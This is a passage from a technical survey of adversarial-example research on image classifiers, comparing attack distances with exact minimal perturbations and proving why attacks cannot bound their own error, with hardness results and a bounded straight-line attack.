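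The attack's larger errors occurred because gradient descent started in the wrong direction and ended in a worse local minimum, often for several target classes of the same image. When Carlini and colleagues first took a small step towards the minimal perturbation, descent converged to it, but choosing that step required already knowing the minimal perturbation. Random first steps did not help much. This is unsurprising because, with 784 pixels, the cosine between a random direction and any particular one is typically only about 0.04.

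### What MIPVerify found that projected gradient descent missed

MIPVerify, a solver by Tjeng and colleagues, found minimal ℓ∞ distances 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. Much of the speedup came from working out in advance which units can't switch between active and inactive within the allowed perturbations. Those units are linear over that range, so the solver needs no binary variables for them. In one convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 units, only 121 on average could switch under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, and MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image. In a network with the same design but different training, 546 units could switch and MIPVerify took 136 seconds.

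This speed allowed Tjeng and colleagues to determine the exact share of MNIST test images that an attacker could get misclassified and compare it with the share they found with projected gradient descent (PGD). The four networks in the table have the same design, and each was trained to be robust at the budget shown. The last column is calculated from the others and covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

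| ℓ∞ budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At the largest budget, PGD overestimated the network's robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Most of its failures were on images whose minimal distance was close to the budget, and it rarely failed when that distance was small. An image with a minimal distance of 0.39 counts as robust at a budget of 0.4 if the attack overestimates its distance by 3%, so small errors in distance can produce a large error in robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget, so that it appears robust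 to PGD.

They also compared exact minimal distances with certified lower bounds from faster methods. On small MNIST networks in ℓ∞, the best lower bound was less than half the minimal distance. Someone relying on that bound could not have ruled out an error of more than 100%, even for an attack that found the exact minimum.

MIPVerify also ran on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units and reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. That network was trained to make proofs easy, and it misclassified 73% of the test images without any attack. The solver only had to determine whether an adversarial example existed within a distance of 8/255 of each image, which is easier than finding the minimal distance.

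### A pool of seven attacks

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a much larger comparison in ℓ∞, using MIPVerify on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small network designs in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with pruning to make the solver's job easier. The 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 weights.

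The pool contained Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, BB, PGD, BIM, the fast gradient sign method and uniform random noise. For each image, Marro and Lombardi kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found. They ran the pool with a slower and a faster group of settings. They then gave MIPVerify up to two hours for its main run on each image. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

With the slower settings, the pool's average distance was 4.09% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With the faster settings, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computation made little difference. The next table shows how each attack did alone with the slower settings.

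| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| BB | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Whole pool | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The pool was far more accurate than any of its members because they failed on different images. BB had the worst average on CIFAR-10 apart from noise, possibly because its step size was too small. With the faster settings, whose step size was 100 times as large, its over-estimate was still 51%. But removing BB from the faster pool doubled the pool's error, from 2.0% to 4.1%, so BB must have found the best perturbation on many images and a very poor one on others. The fast gradient sign method and random noise barely improved the pool.

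With the slower settings, the average over-estimate varied between networks, from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on an adversarially trained MNIST network. On that network, the pool came within 1/255 of the minimal distance on only 49% of the images. Marro and Lombardi plot the results for individual images but do not report the largest error.

As in the earlier study, these averages leave out images for which the solver did not finish, 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network it solved only 56% of the images, so the average over-estimate of 1.4% there covers only those images. But it solved every image on the three smallest CIFAR-10 networks, so unfinished runs can't explain the pool's good results there, where its over-estimates were between 2.1% and 3.1%.

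Marro and Lombardi also tested how well a straight-line formula predicts the minimal distance from the attack distance. The average R², the share of the variation in minimal distances that the formula accounts for, was at least 0.99 for both datasets and both groups of settings. Even with a high R², the formula can have a large relative error for an image with a small minimal distance if distances vary widely between images.

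Such a formula can correct attack distances. Marro and Lombardi fitted one version so that the minimal distance would fall below the corrected value on only 1% of images. On images not used for the fitting, the share was close to 1% for 17 of the 18 networks with either group of settings. For the remaining network, it was about 4% with the faster settings. A second correction, meant to exceed the minimal distance on 99% of images, was less reliable, doing so on only 90% of images for one MNIST network. These corrections apply to images like those used for the fitting, on the same network. Fitting one requires exact distances, which researchers don't have for large networks.

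### Evidence from larger networks

A better attack can still reveal large errors where exact solvers are too slow. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, searched ReLU networks one linear piece at a time. Finding the nearest adversarial point inside a piece is a convex problem, but there are far too many pieces to check. Their ℓ2 attack starts from training images of other classes, bisects to the decision boundary and then solves the convex problem on up to 500 pieces per start, chosen at random near the best point found so far.

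The attack revealed a severe over-estimate of robustness on an MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, apparently the one on which FAB had depended heavily on restarts. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, robust accuracy was 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 restarts, but 3.2% under the new attack. The median distance was above 2.5 for Carlini-Wagner and below 1.5 for the new attack, so Carlini-Wagner over-estimated the true median by at least 67%. FAB later did better still with ten or more starts, so the new attack had also missed some minimal perturbations.

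Results for CIFAR-10 were much closer. On three networks with about 375,000 units each, the attack by Croce and colleagues never left robust accuracy more than 1.4 points above the best attack's, though Carlini-Wagner did slightly better on average. On two networks with 2.9 million units each, their attack and PGD with 1,000 restarts differed by at most 3 points on 100 images. DeepFool did far worse, leaving 44% robust accuracy at one budget where their attack left 22%. PGD and their attack search in very different ways, so their agreement is encouraging, but both may have missed smaller perturbations.

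### When the gradients are uninformative

An attack can do much worse than in the exact comparisons if the gradient gives it no useful direction. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six tests for such problems and for mistakes in running an attack:

1. The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
2. The loss changes by an average of at least 10% between the image and 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001.
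3. The attack found an adversarial example along the way, but the last point is not adversarial.
4. The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps.
5. The perturbation fools a substitute network that the attack used for its gradients, but not the real one.
6. The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation's size.

The sixth result always means the search failed, because with no size limit the attack could turn the image into one from another class.

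Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to defences whose published evaluations were already known to be wrong, then repaired the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence at a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

| Defence | Main problem with the attack | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients round to zero | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Gradients change erratically | 67% | 9% |
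| Random image transformations | Loss changes with each prediction | 32% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignores the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |

These results are for a fixed perturbation budget, so they do not measure the error in distance. For k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 random points at each step. A single such step would use up AttackBench's entire computation budget for an image. Even the best distances in AttackBench may therefore be well above the minimum on this type of network.

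Newer attacks can also have these problems. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, Auto-PGD left 28% or 35% robust accuracy, depending on the loss. Against a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples, it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with a scaled margin, so the choice of loss determined whether the defence appeared to work.

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six published CIFAR-10 defences without known evaluation errors. The sixth test detected a failure on every defence, for between two and ten of the ten images tested, and they call all the evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the image has a weakness but has not necessarily missed a perturbation within the budget of 8/255.

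Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that passing all six tests doesn't prove that an attack is accurate either. The tests would probably have missed the attacks' errors on the very small MNIST network, because those attacks had usable gradients and found successful perturbations, even though smaller ones existed elsewhere.

### Whether the results carry over to large networks

In the exact comparisons, a good pool of attacks came within about 5% of the minimum, but this may not hold on other networks. DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on Marro and Lombardi's small CIFAR-10 networks, but one of the least accurate in AttackBench, which used the same norm and dataset with larger networks. If the ranking of attacks changes this much, the size of their errors may change too.

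Exact comparisons may also favour easy cases. A solver is fastest when few units can switch on or off near the image. The network is then close to linear there, so a gradient is most reliable as a guide to the boundary. Attacks may make their largest errors on the images and networks that take too long to solve, although the studies so far can't confirm this.

Network size alone does not determine an attack's accuracy, and the training method and the norm seem to matter at least as much. The worst error in Croce and colleagues' experiments was on a small MNIST network, while PGD remained accurate on networks with millions of units. Neither study that compared attack distances with exact minima covered ℓ2, the norm for which DeepFool, DDN and the best-known version of Carlini-Wagner were designed. The studies also did not test newer attacks such as FMN and PDPGD, which may be more accurate.

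Computing exact minima is still hard enough to serve as a test for optimisation research. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses language models to search for formulations that solvers can handle faster, and its test problems include computing the minimal ℓ1 distance of a ReLU network.

Over-estimates do less harm when comparing two networks, provided that the attack makes similar errors on both. This was true in Carlini and colleagues' experiment, where adversarial training increased the average minimal distance by a factor of 4.2 on the 35 ℓ∞ runs that finished for both networks, and the attack distances gave a factor of 4.3. The errors differed much more between Croce and colleagues' MNIST networks. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the Carlini-Wagner attack left 0.6% robust accuracy on the ordinary network and 64.4% on the one with ℓ∞ adversarial training. Croce and colleagues' own attack left 0.2% and 3.2%, so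 nearly all of the second network's apparent advantage came from the failure of the Carlini-Wagner attack on it.

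## Why a found perturbation carries no error bound

On small networks, attacks usually found perturbations within a few per cent of the exact minimum size but sometimes found much larger ones, and their output did not show which had happened. Better attacks would make large errors rarer but would still give no error bound, because the values and gradients an attack collects are compatible with any minimal distance between zero and the attack distance. A program that reads the network's weights has more information, but it probably can't compute a good bound quickly for every network.

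### One success and many failures

Finding an adversarial perturbation of size a(x) proves only that the minimum size d(x) is at most a(x). An error bound of r also requires that every perturbation smaller than a(x)/r fails. Each failed query rules out one point, but there are too many points to test one by one. If each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most one of its 256 levels, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² (about 10¹⁴⁶⁶) possible images, and a run of 2,000 queries tests at most 2,000 of them.

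Exhaustive testing is possible only at tiny distances. The smallest change to a stored CIFAR-10 image shifts one entry by one pixel value, which is an ℓ2 distance of 0.004. At most 6,144 images lie that close, so an attack could try them all. Shifting two entries by one value each gives a distance of 0.0055 and about 19 million images. The typical attack distance on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 0.13, more than 20 times as large.

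This one-sidedness matters in Counter-Attack, a defence built by Marro and Lombardi. Counter-Attack runs an attack on each input a classifier receives and flags the input if the attack succeeds within a radius ε. Every flag is correct, because the attack has found a perturbation that changes the class. An input without a flag may still be vulnerable, unless the attack is exact. If Counter-Attack uses certified lower bounds instead, every input it passes is robust within ε, but it may also flag some robust inputs.

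Marro and Lombardi also argue that an attack whose distances were always 10% too large would be as useful as an exact one, since anyone could correct the distances. This is true, but the errors of real attacks vary from image to image. The corrections that Marro and Lombardi fitted therefore predict the minimal distance for most images but don't bound it for any particular image.

### What convergence theorems leave out

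The convergence theorems for SuperDeepFool's projections and for HopSkipJump guarantee at most a stationary point. On the parabola, such a point could be any number of times farther away than the nearest boundary point. A stricter test would have rejected it, because moving along the boundary in either direction reduced the distance.

But a point can pass the stricter test and still be a poor estimate. In the three-class example, the correct class led its rivals by 4 − x and 10 + 10x, and the attack went from 0 to 4. The point x = 4 is a local minimum, since no successful input near it is closer to 0. If the second lead is 10 + 1000x instead, the minimal distance falls from 1 to 0.01. The point x = 4 is still a local minimum, but it is 400 times as far from 0 as the closest successful input.

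Convexity would make a stationary point sufficient. Let g = f_c − f_j be the correct class's lead over class j, and suppose that g is a convex, differentiable function of the input. Then for any two inputs y and z,

g(y) ≥ g(z) + ∇g(z)·(y − z).

Suppose an ℓ2 attack ends at a stationary point z on the boundary. Then g(z) = 0, and z − x points in the direction of −∇g(z). For any other input y with g(y) ≤ 0, the inequality gives ∇g(z)·(y − z) ≤ 0, so (z − x)·(y − z) is at least zero. Therefore

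‖y − x‖² = ‖z − x‖² + 2(z − x)·(y − z) + ‖y − z‖² ≥ ‖z − x‖²,

and no input on class j's side is closer than z. Repeating this for each rival class would give the exact minimal distance without the box.

The proof works because the gradient of a convex function at one point limits the function's value everywhere else. Linear classifiers satisfy the condition, but deep networks generally don't. It's also not enough for the correct class to occupy a convex region, since it does so in the parabola example and the stationary point was still wrong.

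Restarting from many points makes it more likely that one run reaches the global minimum. Törn states in *Global Optimization* that at least one sampled point must lie in that minimum's region of attraction, the set of starting points from which a local search reaches it. The probability that 100 random starts all miss this region is 37% if it contains 1% of the possible starts, and 99% if it contains 0.01%. The region's share of possible starts is unknown for a deep network, and Törn concludes that without further information or assumptions, nobody can judge the quality of a solution after a given number of evaluations.

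### A region that the attack did not query

An attack that uses only forward and backward passes computes the network's logits and gradients at a finite number of points. One can always change the network between those points without affecting the attack.

Take a single input number and a correct class that leads by 4 − x. An attack starts at 0, queries 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and returns a distance of 4. Now subtract

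40 · [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

from the lead. This expression is a narrow bump with a height of 4 at x = 0.5, and it is zero below 0.4 and above 0.6. The lead at 0.5 falls from 3.5 to −0.5, so the class now changes at about 0.49. The five queried values and slopes are the same as before, so the attack still returns 4, more than eight times the minimal distance.

The same construction works for any ReLU network and any deterministic attack:

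1. Choose a point z that the attack did not query, at a distance η from x. There are such points arbitrarily close to x, because the attack made only finitely many queries.
2. Choose a width ρ so small that every queried point is more than ρ away from z in ℓ1.
3. Build the bump b(u) = ReLU(1 − Σ|uᵢ − zᵢ|/ρ), where each absolute value |t| is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The bump equals 1 at z and 0 at every point whose ℓ1 distance from z is ρ or more.
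4. Subtract H · b(u) from the correct class's logit, with H larger than the margin m(z).

The altered network misclassifies z, but the bump is zero around every queried point, so the logits and gradients there are unchanged. The attack's first query therefore returns the same values as before, which leads to the same second query, and so on. The attack returns the same a(x), even though the minimal distance is now at most η. For a CIFAR-10 image, the bump needs 6,145 ReLU units, plus a few to carry its value to the output.

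Suppose a rule could calculate a multiplicative error bound r from the record of a run. If we add the bump with η smaller than a(x)/r, the record stays the same, so the rule still gives r, which is false for the altered network. An additive bound k has the same problem unless k is at least a(x), and a bound that large is useless because it allows a minimal distance of zero.

A randomised attack may query different points on each run, so the bump has to go where a query is unlikely. Suppose the attack makes at most 2,000 queries, and we choose 200,000 small, non-overlapping regions within η of x. Each run can query at most 2,000 of them, so at least one region has no more than a 1% chance of being queried. If we put the bump there, at least 99% of runs go exactly as they would on the original network. Any perturbation these runs find is at least as large as the original minimal distance, and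 we can make η as small a fraction of that distance as we like. Random restarts add queries, but the same argument applies with more regions. Without further assumptions about the network, even an error bound with 95% confidence is therefore impossible.

Researchers in global optimisation have long known of this limit. Neumaier, in *My Views on Some Global Optimization Methods*, writes that methods using only function and gradient values "can never be sure of not having missed the global optimizer". Methods with guarantees need global information about the problem. According to Žilinskas, a search over a broad class of functions converges to the global minimum if its trial points eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. But this result applies to an endless search and does not bound the error when the search stops. *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the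 Oracle Model* (2024) reports that no algorithm, whatever its resources, can compute the set of near-optimal points from function and gradient values alone.

### Do trained networks contain such bumps?

An error bound requires proof that there is no narrow bump like this near the particular input, even though ordinary training probably doesn't produce one. The bump in the one-dimensional example has a slope of 40, so a proof that the margin never changes that fast anywhere in the region would exclude it. Some error bounds are derived from such limits on slope. The gradients from an attack can't provide this proof, because the slope may be steepest between the queried points.

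Even with a known limit on how quickly the model's output can change, checking the region by queries alone would be impractical. An attack could query a grid fine enough that no adversarial example could lie undetected between its points, but for a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with only two values per entry already has 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, points.

The regions that attacks miss don't have to be narrow. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed adversarial examples closer than the ones it found because gradient descent started in the wrong direction. Someone could also add such a region to a network on purpose, much as researchers hid a precision-sensitive component in MNIST networks.

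### NP-completeness

A program that reads the weights can detect the units that form a bump, so the argument about unqueried points does not apply to it. Such a program is limited by computing time instead.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

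A standard NP-complete problem is 3SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must hold. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used it to argue that a general question about ReLU networks is NP-complete: whether any input satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Their network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and computes a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

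1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. Because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues added a component meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this component accepts every value from 0 to 1. If all inputs are ½, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true, so the published construction would classify every formula as satisfiable. They replaced the component with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also filled a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP, so the theorem is still true. It holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

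### From a formula to an adversarial example

Marro and Lombardi proved that an attacker faces an NP-complete problem in deciding whether a ReLU classifier assigns a different class to some input within an ℓ∞ distance ε of x. They assume inputs have a fixed precision, as stored images do. The result also covers targeted attacks and the other ℓp norms with p above zero.

Their reduction turns a formula into a classifier. Take the formula

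(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C) and (not A or B or not C).

The classifier has one input entry per variable. Suppose that each entry can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The original input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.5, so the attacker may use any input. The classifier works as follows:

1. It converts each entry to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, by computing [ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.6)] / 0.1.
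2. It computes the value of each clause, with "not A" as 1 − A.
3. It returns class 1 if all clauses are true and the input is not exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Otherwise it returns class 0.

| Input | A, B, C | Clauses | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last input is an adversarial example, and it corresponds to a solution of the formula: A true, B and C false. Every solution gives an adversarial example in the same way, and a formula without a solution gives a classifier without any. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether an adversarial example exists would therefore solve 3SAT. (Marro and Lombardi's printed formula for "or" lacks a −1 and would always return 1, but this is easy to correct.)

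The result extends to error bounds if the classifier also returns class 1 for the input (1, 1, 1), whatever the formula. If the formula has a solution, the minimal distance is 0.1, because 0.6 already counts as true and 0.5 as false. If it has no solution, (1, 1, 1) is the only adversarial example, and the minimal distance is 0.5. An attack with a guaranteed error factor below 5 would return a distance below 0.5 in the first case and exactly 0.5 in the second, which would reveal whether the formula has a solution. With 256 pixel values, the two distances differ by a factor of about 127. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee an ℓ∞ error factor below about 127 for every ReLU classifier of such images.

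### The logarithmic limit in ℓ1

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the minimal perturbation size within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem applies to real-valued inputs, with size measured in ℓ1.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all n elements. The network has one input per set, and all inputs start at zero. A set counts as chosen once its input exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. The class changes when the chosen sets contain every element.

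For example, if the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}, the smallest cover consists of the first two sets. With three sets the threshold is 2/3, so the smallest perturbation raises two inputs to 2/3, at an ℓ1 distance of 4/3. In general, with d sets, the minimal distance is (1 − 1/d) times the number of sets in the smallest cover. An algorithm that approximates the distance within some factor therefore approximates the size of the cover within the same factor, which earlier work showed is hard for factors below about ln n.

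The theorem describes n as the number of neurons, but in the proof n is the number of elements, and the network needs more units than that. Counting all the units could reduce the constant in front of the logarithm. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9, but the theorem only describes how the limit grows and does not set one for a network of a given size.

This proof depends on the choice of norm. In ℓ∞, raising every input by a given amount produces the same distance as raising one input by that amount, so the distance does not depend on the size of the cover. In ℓ2, the distance grows with the square root of that size, so the same construction would rule out only approximation factors up to about √(ln n).

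The theorem limits certified lower bounds as well as attacks. If a lower bound is always within a factor r of the minimal distance, multiplying it by r gives an upper estimate with the same guarantee. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even some algorithms slower than polynomial time can't give this guarantee.

### Proving that no smaller perturbation exists

A successful perturbation proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, and anyone can check it with one forward pass. There is no equally simple proof that every perturbation within ε fails. Marro and Lombardi point out that deciding whether they all fail is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP are different. If so, some networks are robust at some inputs without any short proof of it, and even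 an attack that returned the exact minimal distance could not always supply a short proof that it had done so, however long it ran.

Training a robust network combines both kinds of problem, because it means finding parameters for which every perturbation fails. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such parameters exist, even for a single input, is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that is probably harder than NP. If Counter-Attack uses an exact attack, fooling it with perturbations larger than its radius is equally hard in the worst case.

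### What hardness does not rule out

These theorems concern the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to occur in practice. The theorems are therefore compatible with average errors of 2% to 5% on small trained networks. They also don't predict which trained networks are hard.

Exact solvers can also run much faster than their worst case. Katz and colleagues expected this of their solver because it could ignore many ReLU units during a search. They used it to prove several properties of 300-ReLU networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time, for any number of inputs, if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. A program can then try every combination of active and inactive units and solve a linear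 problem for each.

Despite the theorems, one can still compute an error bound for a particular input. They rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a good factor for every network in advance, but a fast method may prove a good factor for some images. The paper with the logarithmic limit also introduces fast methods for computing certified lower bounds. On a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, one of them took about a second per image in ℓ∞. Its average lower bound was 0.022, and the average attack distance was 0.148, almost 7 times as large.

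If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time program could use a network's weights to find the exact minimal distances for stored images. Existing attacks would still have no error bound, because the argument about unqueried points does not assume that P differs from NP.

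## Methods that do bound the error

An error bound requires information about how the network behaves between the points that an attack queries. This information can be a limit on how fast the scores or their gradients change, or it can come from a calculation with the weights that covers a whole region. Some of the methods below establish it by proof and others estimate it from samples, but only a proof gives a real bound.

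### A straight line to the decision boundary

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no earlier work on fast attacks had bounded the error, and they designed an attack simple enough to analyse. Unlike DeepFool, it computes the gradient only once, at the input x, and follows it in a straight line until the class changes. The length of that line, t, is the attack distance.

The attack has two versions. Closest Boundary searches once for each rival class, using the gradient of the correct class's lead over that class, and keeps the smallest t. Fast Outer Boundary uses the margin function instead, so it needs only one search however many classes there are.

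To find the crossing, the attack starts from a large distance, halves it repeatedly and keeps the smallest tested distance at which the class has changed. It then bisects between zero and that distance. This search can miss the first crossing. Suppose the class changes at 0.3, changes back at 0.4 and changes again at 0.9. Starting from 1, the attack tests 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, finds that only 1 changes the class, and bisects to the crossing at 0.9.

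On the parabola 1 − x − 8y² = 0, the attack returns a perturbation of length 0.27 for the input (0, 0.1), where the minimal distance is 0.25. For the origin, it returns one of length 1, as DeepFool does, although the minimal distance is 0.348.

### The theorem

Brau and colleagues' theorem covers two classes and the ℓ2 norm. For every angle α below 45 degrees, there is a distance σ such that every input within σ of the decision boundary satisfies

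d(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ 2 cos α · d(x).

The factor 2 cos α, written ρ below, lies between √2 and 2. With ρ = 1.461, for example, the attack over-estimates the minimal distance by at most 46%. The theorem assumes that:

- the function f that separates the classes has derivatives of every order;
- f is positive everywhere outside some ball, which keeps the boundary within a limited region;
- the gradient of f is not zero anywhere on the boundary.

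The left-hand inequality is immediate, because the attack ends on the boundary. The argument for the other one goes as follows:

1. Close to the boundary, each input x has a single nearest boundary point p, and the shortest path to p runs along the gradient at p.
2. The gradient changes smoothly, so if x is close enough to p, the gradients at x and p differ by an angle of less than α.
3. A smooth boundary looks almost flat from close up. Write r for the distance from x to p. Within r of p, the boundary lies inside a flat slab that extends βr to each side of the tangent plane at p.
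4. The attack's line leaves the far side of this slab after a distance of at most (1 + β)r / cos α. The class has changed by then, so the first crossing is no farther away.
5. Setting β = cos 2α turns this distance into 2 cos α · r.

The factor stays above √2 only because the last step makes the slab's thickness depend on the angle. If α is 10 degrees and β is 0.1, the same argument gives a factor of 1.12, but only in a narrower band around the boundary.

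### How close to the boundary is close enough

The theorem is useful only if σ is known. Brau and colleagues derive a formula for a safe value, which for ρ = 1.461 is

σ = 0.135 × (smallest gradient length) / (largest curvature).

Curvature here means the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. Both quantities apply throughout a neighbourhood of the boundary. (The printed derivation mixes an ℓ1 distance with an ℓ2 distance by mistake, but using ℓ2 throughout gives the same formula.) For a linear classifier, the curvature is zero and σ is unlimited.

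The parabola's gradient is never shorter than 1, and its curvature is 16 everywhere, so σ is about 0.008. The origin is 0.348 away from the boundary, far outside this range. Ignoring σ and dividing t by 1.461 would give a lower bound of 0.684, almost twice the true minimum.

The theorem does provide a valid lower bound for inputs farther away:

d(x) ≥ min(σ, t(x)/ρ).

If d(x) were smaller than both σ and t(x)/ρ, x would be within σ of the boundary. The theorem would then give t(x) ≤ ρ·d(x), which contradicts d(x) < t(x)/ρ. So d(x) is at least the smaller of the two numbers. At the origin, this lower bound is 0.008, which is correct but allows DeepFool's answer to be up to 119 times too large.

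For a deep network, the formula requires the smallest gradient and the largest curvature over a region, which an attack's queries cannot establish. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to obtain. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness assumption. Brau and colleagues suggest treating such a network as an approximation of a smooth function, but that function must bend sharply wherever a unit switches on. Softplus is the usual smooth replacement for a ReLU, and a softplus that stays within 0.001 of the ReLU has a second derivative of about 170 at its sharpest bend, so the resulting σ may be tiny. With Fast Outer Boundary, the margin function also has a kink wherever the strongest rival class changes, even if all the logits are smooth.

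### Estimating σ from data

Brau and colleagues could not calculate σ for their networks, so they estimated it from a random 60% of the test images. They found the images in this sample on which t was more than ρ times the minimal distance, and used the smallest minimal distance among them as the estimate.

This requires minimal distances, which they did not have either. In the January 2022 preprint, they approximated them with a penalty attack similar to Carlini-Wagner. In the accepted version, they used the smallest distance found by the penalty attack, DeepFool or DDN, because they had noticed that the penalty attack was not always the best of the three. The table shows the average distances from the accepted version and the estimates of σ for ρ = 1.461. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

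| Dataset | Smallest of three attacks | Penalty attack | DeepFool | Closest Boundary | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.172 | 1.198 | 1.526 | 1.467 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.318 | 0.385 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 0.346 | 0.483 | 0.13 |
| German traffic signs | 1.204 | 1.262 | 1.516 | 1.667 | 0.58 |

Closest Boundary was less accurate than DeepFool on every dataset except MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its average distance was 71% above the best known, compared with 22% for DeepFool. It used about 17 passes per rival class, only one of them a backward pass, while the penalty attack used about 50,000 passes per image.

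These averages cover only images fairly close to the boundary, with a best known distance below 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and below 2 on the other two datasets. The preprint's averages had no such limit. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.493 for the penalty attack, 0.723 for DeepFool and 1.093 for Closest Boundary. Without the limit, Closest Boundary's average was 2.2 times the penalty attack's, compared with 1.7 times in the accepted version. This fits the theory, which guarantees accuracy only near the boundary.

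Brau and colleagues then tested whether any attack could find a perturbation smaller than t/1.461 on images within the estimated σ, which would be impossible if σ were correct. The text of the accepted version reports one exception each on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the caption of the corresponding graph gives three and five. A separate comparison in the paper implies one exception on each of those two datasets, two on MNIST and four on the traffic signs.

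The test found only a handful of exceptions among 700 to 1,000 images per dataset, but it was easier to pass than those counts suggest because some of the images had also been used to estimate σ. The estimate is defined so that those images cannot be exceptions when compared with the same best known distances. On CIFAR-10, 852 images were within the estimated σ, and only about 40% of them, or 340, would not have been used for the estimate. The 852 images are also less than a tenth of the test set.

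Errors in the estimate would all make σ too large, which is unsafe. A larger sample could only lower σ, because it might include an exception closer to the boundary. If the three attacks overestimated an image's minimal distance, the computed ratio of t to that distance would be too small, and a real exception could go unnoticed. Dividing t by 1.461 may therefore be a good rule of thumb near the boundary, but it does not certify a lower bound for any particular image.

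### Lower bounds from slope and curvature

A limit on slope gives a lower bound without any attack. In the theorem of Weng and colleagues, it is the correct class's lead over a rival, g(x), divided by the lead's Lipschitz constant L. The constant only has to hold within some radius R of the input, in which case the lower bound is

min(g(x)/L, R).

The choice of R matters because a larger R can include steeper slopes. On the parabola, the gradient's length at height y is √(1 + 256y²), so the largest slope within R of the origin is √(1 + 256R²).

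| Radius R | Largest slope | 1 / slope | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 0.530 | 0.100 |
| 0.246 | 4.06 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 8.06 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 16.03 | 0.062 | 0.062 |

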